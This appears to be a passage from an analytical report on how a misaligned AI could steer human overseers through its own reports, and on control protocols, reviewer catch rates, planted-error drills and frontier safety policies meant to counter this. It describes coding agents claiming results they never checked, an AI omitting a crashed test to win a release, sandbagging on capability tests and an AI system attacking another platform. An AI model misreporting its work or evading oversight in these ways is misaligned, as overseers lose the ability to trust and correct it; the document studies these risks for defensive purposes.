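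Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) see the program as a retreat from the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

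These restrictions matter particularly for steering, because an engineer's remark that a test run looked odd, or a message asking a colleague why a benchmark had gone missing, is information that the AI did not write. If a misaligned model had slanted the official record, such messages and remarks might be the only sign. The other useful source is raw material from the model. The pilots give better access to this, since Transluce will be able to read models' unedited reasoning and many transcripts, and use some of its own tools on them.

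Working inside the company also lets assessors examine models earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using the model internally. Apollo gives the example of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But a pilot lasting weeks or months doesn't place an assessor with the manager every day, so it is better suited to discovering that a company's reports have been slanted for some time than to stopping a release that depends on today's report.

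### Human oversight in EU law

European law recognises that human overseers may simply agree with the machine. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware that they may rely too much on its output, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

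Awareness is a modest aim, given how little general warnings helped people tell good advice from bad. The article is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Separate verification matters because two officers who look at the match together, or read the same summary of it, could satisfy a rule that required only two signatures while making the same mistake.

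The obligations for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. In 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Even then, Article 14 will govern how people oversee particular high-risk systems in use. It won't require a second signature when a manager at an AI company decides to release the next model after reading an overnight report.

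## What follows for control protocols

Many control protocols end with a person. Software monitors an AI agent, lets its routine actions through and sends doubtful ones to a reviewer, who can stop them. If every bad action has to pass both the monitor and the reviewer, then

share of bad actions stopped = share the monitor flags × the reviewer's catch rate

Suppose the monitor flags 90% of bad actions. If the reviewer catches 90% of those, the protocol stops 81% of bad actions. If the reviewer catches 39%, the protocol stops 35%, and a perfect monitor would raise that only to 39%.

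The 39% comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people who knew some Python completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case but still passed the automatic checks. Participants were told that these checks covered only basic functionality. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects that passed the checks.

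Participants' confidence and experience would have been poor guides to that figure. In 34 of the 43 misses, participants rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. Skill in Python helped, with advanced programmers fixing 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though each group had only six or seven people. The task mattered even more, since participants fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another. A reviewer's catch rate therefore depends on the kind of error.

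The rate may also change from hour to hour. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct piece of work came in between. These numbers are small, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. If the difference is real, a company that measures its reviewers just after an incident will overestimate how often they fix defects.

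A company that wants to know how often its reviewers catch bad actions has to measure this on its own work. Borrowing a figure from another study is risky because, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, controlled research on oversight relies mostly on artificial checking tasks.

### One review, step by step

Suppose a protocol sends the overnight safety test to the manager for review because a release depends on it. The AI's own account can enter at every step of this process.

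| Step | Where the AI's account enters | What could replace or balance it |
|---|---|---|
| The case arrives | The AI's summary describes what is at issue | The original test plan and the monitor's reason for flagging the case |
| The manager finds out what happened | The AI's report lists the tests and results | Records that other software made while the tests ran |
| The manager forms a view | The AI's recommendation comes with the report | A view the manager writes down before opening the recommendation |
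| The manager weighs the options | The AI argues for release | The best case for release and the best case for holding back |
| The manager checks doubtful points | The AI suggests what to look up | A list of checks that a person draws up |
| The manager decides | The AI's confidence settles any remaining doubt | A rule that holds the model back unless certain evidence is present |

### Records the AI did not write

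*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of the agents' actions. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection that Transluce also used in its study of overselling. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about 9% of the agent's actions.

Reports have to be short, so the omissions alone prove little. Some reports also made claims that no action supported, which is more worrying. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running any tests. The researchers hand-checked only 99 claims, chosen to cover different verdicts by an AI checker, so their sample can't show how common such unsupported claims are.

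When an agent departed from its stated plan, its report also tended to resemble the plan more than what it had done. This comparison used only six broad types of action, and it doesn't show intent to mislead. But a manager who checks the report against the plan may find that they match even though the agent did something else.

The log is better evidence because the software around the agent records each action as it happens. For the release decision, that software must also keep the log where the agent can't edit it. But logs are hard to read. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they reviewed a detailed display of an agent's steps. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully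 change their accuracy.

Software can compare some claims with the log for the manager. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claimed outcome for which the log contains no action that verified it. If nobody had run the test, the manager would then see a warning beside "The model passed", even if they suspected nothing. Making checks easy seems to matter in general. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five earlier studies, with 731 people, in which an AI's explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out.

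### Writing down a view first

In the trial of statistical analysts, the agent usually stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. An obvious remedy is to have the analyst take a position first. Forensic examiners follow a similar procedure, called Linear Sequential Unmasking, in which they record their interpretation of the evidence before they see information that could bias them. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) recommends an expanded version for mental health experts, on the grounds that awareness of one's biases is not enough to correct them.

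*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this order on 19 professional veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings with the help of an AI. Eleven saw the AI's verdicts together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the verdicts, and could then revise it.

| | AI's verdicts shown at once | Provisional diagnosis first |
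|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

The two accuracy rows cover only the findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, and the differences in them are small enough to be chance. Still, they suggest that writing down a view first makes people somewhat more cautious about both good and bad AI advice. The radiologists who did this took no more time, but they changed their diagnosis in only 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. Since the AI was more accurate than they were overall, this stubbornness was a drawback. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they and the AI disagreed, which is when another opinion would be most useful. A protocol could avoid that by automatically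 getting a second opinion whenever the two disagree.

A written view gives little protection if it is only a guess. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 27 people. When the AI contradicted a person's first answer, people with the lowest confidence in that answer switched to the AI's 82% of the time, and those with the highest confidence switched 36% of the time. The manager therefore needs the independent records, and enough time to read them, before writing down a view.

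In the research from other settings that *AI Watchdog* reviews, methods that make people think before they see or accept an AI's answer have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have, at least in one-off decisions. But three such methods did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes never showing the reviewer the AI's answer. A person and the AI judge the case separately, and their verdict stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides. In simulations using ten existing datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos, this method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice.

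The arrangement did about 10 points better than ordinary advice when the AI was right but about 12 points worse when it was wrong, a weakness that matters for control and that the average doesn't show. People working alone tended to make the same mistakes as the AI, so the second person rejected a wrong AI answer only 47% of the time. By contrast, people who started with the right answer and then saw wrong advice kept their answer 80% of the time.

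The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gain was roughly 0.77 × 10.4 = 8.0 points and the loss was roughly 0.23 × 11.9 = 2.7 points. The arrangement is therefore worse than ordinary advice if accepting a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which is probably true of releasing a dangerous model. Approval in such cases should require more than agreement between one person and the AI.

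### The case for each option, and the search for evidence

Showing the manager the best case for both options is meant to counter a one-sided case. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AI conference AAAI, tested this with 192 people who answered difficult two-option questions while chatting with GPT-3.5. Those who also saw the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, and the others 69%. The model alone scored 75%, so neither group did better than someone who accepted all its answers.

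The model in that experiment had no stake in the outcome. But a misaligned AI could write a strong case for release and a weak one against it, as the politician's AI did in Rushing's story. Someone else should therefore write the case against release, preferably a person who has seen the test log.

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time to check. Over several weeks, they had 106 freelancers answer 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first recorded how likely they thought each answer was. They then saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and updated their estimate. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI. Half of them also received a list of points to look into, written by GPT-4.

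The list did not help. People who had it answered 73% of the questions correctly and people without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 75%. Domain experts reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 got wrong and judged that only 39% of the points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. The research had some value, because their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. But many treated a failure to find anything against the answer as evidence for it. One participant, who was wrong, explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer". A newcomer to surgery who searches for 20 minutes may find nothing against a wrong answer, so finding nothing is weak evidence that the answer is right. Everyone had written down an estimate before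 seeing GPT-4's answer, but this did not prevent the problem.

The participants were not experts, GPT-4 is an old model, and Recchia and colleagues stress that their results provide little evidence about more elaborate methods, such as debates over several rounds. They also re-examined an earlier study in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more messages with the model were right less often. The researchers suspect that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That is a sensible way to get a good score, but it provides no oversight of the answers people can't judge, and there will be more of those as models improve.

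A manager could make the search more informative by deciding beforehand what would show that the recommendation is wrong, and where to find it. If a test crashed, for example, the log should show that it started but not that it finished. If the manager looks for that pattern and doesn't find it, that is evidence that no test crashed. Recchia and colleagues did not test this method, but it addresses the mistake their participants described.

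### A safe default that does not depend on doubt

Many protocols could include a rule such as "if in doubt, hold the model back". The rule works only if reviewers notice that they are in doubt, and an AI's answer can stop them feeling doubt even when they still have reason to. In the film studies by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who could get an AI's answer rarely declined to answer, even when reminded before every question that a wrong answer would cost them money.

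It would be safer to block release by default when evidence is missing. The manager would hold the model back if any planned test had no independent record, if the manager's written view differed from the AI's recommendation, or if nobody had answered the case against release. Even a manager who feels sure can still see that a test has no result. This rule will cause some needless delays, and it assumes that waiting is safe.

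### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Exercises with planted errors can train reviewers and measure what share of the errors they catch. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes such exercises for any organisation whose staff rely on AI advice. The exercises should also include work without errors, as should any test of training.

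Airports already test their staff this way. Software adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of passengers' bags, and afterwards tells the security officer that the threat was not real. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who find too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. Officers at one European airport found 88% of the planted threats (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Earlier studies had found rates of about 80% to 90%.

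Measuring a low miss rate takes many planted errors. Suppose a company wants to show that a reviewer misses fewer than 5% of errors. A reviewer who misses exactly 5% has a 0.95ⁿ chance of catching n errors in a row. To conclude with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is lower, the company needs a run so long that this reviewer would have at most a 5% chance of achieving it:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The chance is 5.1% with 58 planted errors and 4.8% with 59, so the test needs 59 errors and the reviewer must catch all of them. The same calculation gives the number of errors needed for other miss rates, and for a test that allows one miss.

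| To show that the miss rate is below | Planted errors needed if the reviewer catches all | Planted errors needed if the reviewer misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The company has to choose the test before it starts, because otherwise it could keep adding errors until the reviewer passed. At one planted error a week, planting all 59 would take more than a year. Good reviewers will also often fail. Someone who misses only 2% of errors has about a 30% chance of catching all 59, and someone who catches 88%, the airport's average, has about one chance in 1,900. Combining several reviewers' results would be quicker, but a good average could hide one poor reviewer.

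The calculation also assumes that the planted errors are a fair sample of the real ones. At the airport, 51 officers rated 600 of the planted images, and Riz à Porta and colleagues estimated that 34% of all such images looked unrealistic. Some showed a threat where nobody would try to hide it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They conclude that the 88% probably overstates the share of real threats officers would find. If officers found every unrealistic planted threat, they found only about 82% of the rest. Planted threats are still useful for comparing officers, since those who find more of them also do better in a separate certification test.

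An AI's deliberate falsehoods may differ even more from planted ones. Planted errors cover only the failures that trainers thought of, and they need a clear right answer so that the company can score them. An omission or a slanted judgment call may not have a clear right answer, and a reviewer who caught 59 out of 59 false test results has shown little about whether they would catch either.

Planted errors also change what reviewers look for. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) studied the tendency to miss things more often when they are rare. Students searched screens of similar shapes for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. The researchers then added trials with planted letters and told the students afterwards where the letter had been. When every planted letter was a T, for example, students found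 more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. In a later experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted more often.

Planting errors makes reviewers better at finding errors of the same kind, which is a good reason to plant them, to vary them, and to have people outside the review team design some. Becker and colleagues think the benefit comes from making targets seem more common, so the catch rate a company measures during regular testing may not last if the testing stops. The company should treat that rate as an optimistic estimate of how often reviewers would catch an AI's deliberate errors, and design the rest of the protocol to cope with a lower one.

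### What careful review costs

Careful review takes time. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the code. At those rates, a manager with thirty reports would need 5.4 hours instead of 2.9. The arrangement that Berger and colleagues propose needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

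When reviewers write down their own view first, the good advice they reject may be a greater loss than the time they spend. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who had started with a wrong answer accepted the AI's correct one only 34% of the time. Among the veterinary radiologists, those who wrote down a view first were 2 percentage points less accurate when the AI was right and 4 points more accurate when it was wrong. If the step had the same effects on 10,000 recommendations, of which 1% were wrong, reviewers would reject 198 more good recommendations and catch four more bad ones, or lose about 50 good ones for each extra bad one caught. If 20% were wrong, they would lose only two good ones for each extra bad one caught.

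So the better the AI usually is, the more harm a wrong approval must do to justify the precaution. Approving a dangerous model could easily do more than 50 times as much harm as a needless delay, but approving a badly formatted spreadsheet would not. A company can therefore save the full procedure for a few decisions, such as releases and changes to the monitoring software. It should choose them by how much harm a mistake could do, not by how uncertain the AI claims to be, because otherwise the AI would determine which of its own claims get careful review.

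## What capability thresholds measure, and what they miss

Leading AI developers mostly use capability thresholds to decide which few cases get their most careful checks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares twelve developers' safety policies and finds such thresholds in nine. These thresholds are awkward to apply to persuasion, because a misaligned AI may need so little persuasive skill to steer its overseers.

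### How a threshold works

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from a threat scenario, a foreseeable way for a model to cause severe harm. The company identifies the minimum capability a model would need to cause that harm and calls this a Critical Capability Level. It tests new models for the capability and sets an alert threshold slightly below the critical level to warn staff before a later model reaches it. A model at the critical level needs stronger protection against theft and, before release, a safety case, which is a structured argument that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable.

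In Google DeepMind's tests of hacking ability, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set, but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish, according to the company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). These results put the model above the alert threshold but below the critical level, so the company released it and kept its existing safeguards against cyberattacks.

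An OpenAI model has crossed the company's highest capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for each danger, High and Critical, and tells the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that a model called Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded, which included monitoring all of Astra's work with software tools and pausing much of that work until it met stricter security rules. *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September.

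Thresholds like these work when the harm requires an ability that models don't have yet, and when tests can detect when they acquire it. Even for hacking, tests can come too late. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

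### Where the policies put persuasion

Developers disagree about whether persuasion belongs in these policies. The table compares the two policies above with the version of Anthropic's policy that METR examined in December 2025 and with the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The entries for the Code follow METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws on the Code.

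| Document | Persuasion and manipulation | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | An exploratory level, for misuse by people | Levels for stealth, situational awareness and AI research ability |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Outside the framework | Safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model rated High for cybersecurity |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Not a listed threat | A threshold for automated AI research |
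| EU Code of Practice | Developers always assess it | Developers always assess "loss of control", as a separate risk |

Google DeepMind added its manipulation level in September 2025 and announced it in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The level remains in version 3.1, which Google DeepMind still listed as its newest in late July 2026. A model reaches the level when it can manipulate people well enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" through its interactions with them, "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale".

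The level belongs to the part of the framework on misuse, where a person uses the model to manipulate other people. For misuse, the framework requires safeguards on how people use a model only when Google offers it to outsiders. If Google used a highly manipulative model to brief its own managers, the manipulation level would call for better protection against theft of the model but would not restrict the briefings. Google DeepMind also argues against very costly security at this level, because the harm would build up slowly and society could defend itself. That may be true of a propaganda campaign, but a manipulated manager can approve a dangerous release in a minute, which leaves little time for anyone to respond.

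Google DeepMind handles misalignment separately. A model reaches one level when it has enough situational awareness (the ability to find and use facts about its own deployment) and stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight) that the company can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. Higher levels concern models that greatly accelerate or fully automate AI research. The Gemini 3 Pro report names "decision sabotage" as one of three ways a misaligned model might cause severe harm. It argues that a model would need basic situational awareness and stealth equal to that of the best humans to cause such harm. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges.

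Such a high standard of stealth makes sense if skilled people and monitoring software are looking for sabotage, but less so if the only oversight is a manager reading the agent's summary, because the agent needs hardly any stealth to leave out a crashed test.

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion. Its Critical level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest, which is close to superhuman persuasion, the last step on the scale of persuasive skill. The second version, from April 2025, dropped the category. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

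The new version tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit these criteria but did not specify which it failed. It argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory matter. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to respond but did not think this excused the company.

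OpenAI's reasoning applies better to elections than to the oversight of AI. Shifting public opinion takes time, and opponents can respond. But if an AI persuades an overseer to release a dangerous model, the harm may be impossible to undo. OpenAI could object that this risk isn't new, since dishonest employees have always been able to mislead their managers. However, an AI could write the overnight reports for every team in a company, which no employee does.

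OpenAI's framework still covers part of the problem under another name. The company researches, but does not yet formally track, the ability and tendency of models to undermine safeguards, for instance by deception. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. A model with modest hacking skills could write a false test report while staying well below the cybersecurity threshold.

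In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. The announcement covers monitoring, alignment and security but does not mention persuasion. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for the new practices that the company was still writing.

Of the twelve policies that METR compared in 2025, only those of Google DeepMind and the chipmaker NVIDIA listed persuasion or manipulation. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy covered weapons of mass destruction, automated AI research and cyberattacks. Anthropic's 2026 risk reports come closer to covering steering, since they consider whether a model might influence decisions in powerful organisations.

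The EU Code comes closest. It covers the distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour by "targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" through persuasion, deception or personalised messages. A manager who decides whether to release a powerful model could count as a high-stakes decision-maker. Because the definition includes deception, a false report could fall under it even if the report contained no argument. The Code leaves developers to decide how to measure the risk.

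### Google DeepMind's nine studies

One inexpensive way to measure persuasion is to have one model argue with another. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this for the Shanghai AI Laboratory in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* and found that newer reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones. They also trained models to resist persuasion, which reduced shifts in the models' opinions by up to 62%. Such tests give some evidence about whether one AI could talk another out of flagging a bad action, but they don't measure how people respond.

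Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, while others turned over cards with printed information. Everyone then gave their opinion again and chose whether to act on it, first by making a commitment in principle and then with money.

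The model had a hidden goal in every conversation. In one condition, the researchers told it to pursue the goal with specific manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it the goal without mentioning tactics and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. They measured how successfully the model changed what people believed or did, and separately measured how often it used manipulative tactics.

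The model did change beliefs and behaviour, but using manipulative tactics more often did not consistently make it more successful. Sabour and colleagues similarly found that giving a list of tactics to an adviser with a hidden aim made little difference. Developers can count tactics in a transcript without recruiting participants, but the count may not predict whether a model succeeds. A developer that relied on the count could pass a model that persuades people with a few well-chosen facts and fail one whose flattery convinces nobody.

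Success in one field did not predict success in another either. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that the model was least effective on health, where the researchers tested which dietary supplements people preferred. The finance studies used simulated investments. People may have firmer habits and opinions about their own health than about an unfamiliar investment, which would fit the earlier evidence that people are easier to sway when they have no settled view. But the tasks also differed, and the studies can't separate these explanations. Results also varied between countries.

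Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers should test manipulation in the high-stakes settings where people will use the model. None of the three fields they tested involved reviewing an AI's work, so a low score on supplements or investments would be weak evidence that a model couldn't mislead a release manager.

The cards also affect what the studies measure. They presented one option more favourably than the other, so people who never met the AI still read a one-sided case. The comparison is

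uplift = shift after talking to the model − shift after reading the cards

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cards move 20 people in 100 to the favoured option and the model moves 28. The uplift, 8 percentage points, is the right figure for estimating how much more damage a propagandist could do with an AI than with leaflets. An overseer needs to know about all 28, because the AI can present a one-sided case, as the cards do. A model that did no better than the cards would show no uplift but would still change 20 decisions.

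In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro outperformed the non-AI baseline but did not significantly outperform earlier models or reach the alert threshold. This is fairly reassuring about the misuse the level is meant to cover. The tests can't show what happens when serious harm is at stake, because causing such harm in an experiment would be unethical. They also can't show what happens when people have relied on the same AI for a year.

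### An ability that models already have

If nobody checks an agent's reports, a persuasion score can't show when the agent becomes able to steer its overseers. The agent only needs to be able to write "The model passed the safety test," which software could do long before language models existed. Every model would cross a threshold set that low, so the threshold couldn't help a developer decide which models need more safeguards. If the threshold were higher, a model could stay below it and still steer overseers who don't check its reports.

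The risk still grows as models improve, but for reasons that a persuasion test would mostly miss. One reason is that the more often an AI has been right, the more weight its plain statements carry, even if they are no better argued. A test in which strangers talk to a model for a few minutes can't measure this effect, because the participants don't have time to learn how reliable the model is.

Another reason is the model's role in the organisation. Suppose a company uses a model to tidy up the wording of its safety reports, then lets the same model run the tests and write the reports. The model's capability test scores haven't changed, but a false sentence from it can now decide whether a release goes ahead.

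A model's motive matters as well as its ability. In the labelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues, the judge model's ability stayed the same, but its honesty depended on what its labels would be used for.

### What a persuasion threshold can still do

Defenders of a threshold can reply that a plain assertion works only on people who have no firm view and don't check. A propagandist who wants to change millions of votes faces people who already hold opinions and haven't asked to hear new ones. An AI that wants an alert manager to ignore a failed test faces the same problem on a smaller scale. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, argument added a great deal when people already felt sure of their answers.

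This reply is right, and it means the threshold is useful for oversight as well as for preventing misuse. Once a company keeps records the AI can't edit and has someone argue the other side, a misaligned AI has to persuade people who have seen evidence against it, so its success depends much more on skill. A sharp rise in a model's persuasion score would then be a sign that the company's reviewers might no longer be able to resist its arguments. The company could test the reviewers again, or rely more on rules that leave no room for argument, such as blocking a release when a test has no independent record.

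But this makes crossing the threshold a warning that existing checks may fail. If a company waited for that warning before introducing any checks, a misaligned AI could have steered its overseers with plain assertions the whole time.

Google DeepMind could use its manipulation level for this second purpose without changing the definition much. The definition refers to "identified high stakes contexts", and the company could identify the approval of its own models as one. It would then need to test the model on experienced staff who review the model's work, and to apply the resulting safeguards inside Google.

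### Measuring the people and the AI together

The company could instead measure how many errors reviewers catch in its own workflow, and set a minimum catch rate rather than a maximum persuasion score.

The minimum depends on how likely the AI is to try something. If q is the chance that it attempts one damaging falsehood in a year, and reviewers catch a share c of such attempts, then the chance that one gets through is q(1 − c). To keep that chance at or below a tolerated level r, the company needs

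c ≥ 1 − r/q

Suppose the company will tolerate a 1% chance of a successful attempt. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI makes an attempt, its reviewers must catch at least 90% of attempts. A control protocol assumes that the AI may be misaligned, so it is safer to treat an attempt as certain (q = 1), which raises the minimum to 99%. By the earlier calculation, showing that a reviewer misses fewer than 1% of errors takes at least 299 planted errors. A company is unlikely to show this for one person's unaided judgment, which is a good argument for adding records and automatic rules instead of relying on vigilance.

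The existing documents allow such a measure. OpenAI's framework lists human oversight as a possible safeguard against a misaligned model, and it requires the company to choose a measure of each safeguard's effectiveness and a threshold for it. The outside critique objects that the framework generally doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, so OpenAI could satisfy the requirement with a weak test. Under the passage of the EU Code that METR quotes, developers are to define risk levels by a model's capabilities but may add other suitable measures, which could include a catch rate. The passage also requires at least one level that the model hasn't reached, so a level for plain assertion alone wouldn't be enough.

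Catch rates don't cover judgment calls, where there is no error to catch. For these, a company could randomly vary the AI's preference, as Herdağdelen and colleagues did, and measure how much people's choices follow it. The company might then require a second, independent analysis wherever the effect was large. Any of these figures would go out of date when the company changed the model or gave reviewers less time.

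### Tying safeguards to authority

A company could also base its safeguards on what would happen if people acted on the AI's advice without checking it. Advice that could lead people to release a model or weaken its monitoring would need independent evidence, however poorly the AI scored on persuasion.

Google DeepMind's framework defines "high-risk internal deployments" by their purpose, such as building the company's security systems or automating AI research. Once a model reaches the capability level for stealth and situational awareness, or one of the levels for AI research, it can be deployed this way only after an internal body judges the remaining risk acceptable. METR's template would have developers run lighter tests before they give a model new tools or use it for significant internal operations.

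An organisation can see how it uses an AI without testing it. For example, it knows whether the AI's reports go to the release manager, and the AI can't hide this. That is a considerable advantage, because a misaligned model might deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities. OpenAI lists this behaviour, known as sandbagging, among its research categories.

The drawback of requiring safeguards for every influential use is that a company will spend money guarding against models too simple to pursue any aim. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its most capable models adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored, and independent human review would cost more. Google DeepMind limits the expense by requiring safeguards only when a capable model is put to a risky use. That is sensible, provided the capability it looks for is one a misaligned AI would need, such as understanding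 its situation and hiding what it does, rather than skill in argument.

Companies also have an incentive to understate how important their uses of AI are. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability. Deciding which deployments count as high-risk is one such judgment. A company can truthfully call an AI "advisory" because a manager signs every decision, even if the manager has never refused its advice.

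An AI can gain authority without anyone deciding to grant it. A team might start by reading the test logs alongside the AI's summary, then open the logs only when the summary looks odd, and eventually stop opening them, all under the same written policy. The company could detect this shift by regularly sampling important decisions and counting how many depended on a statement from the AI that nobody had checked.
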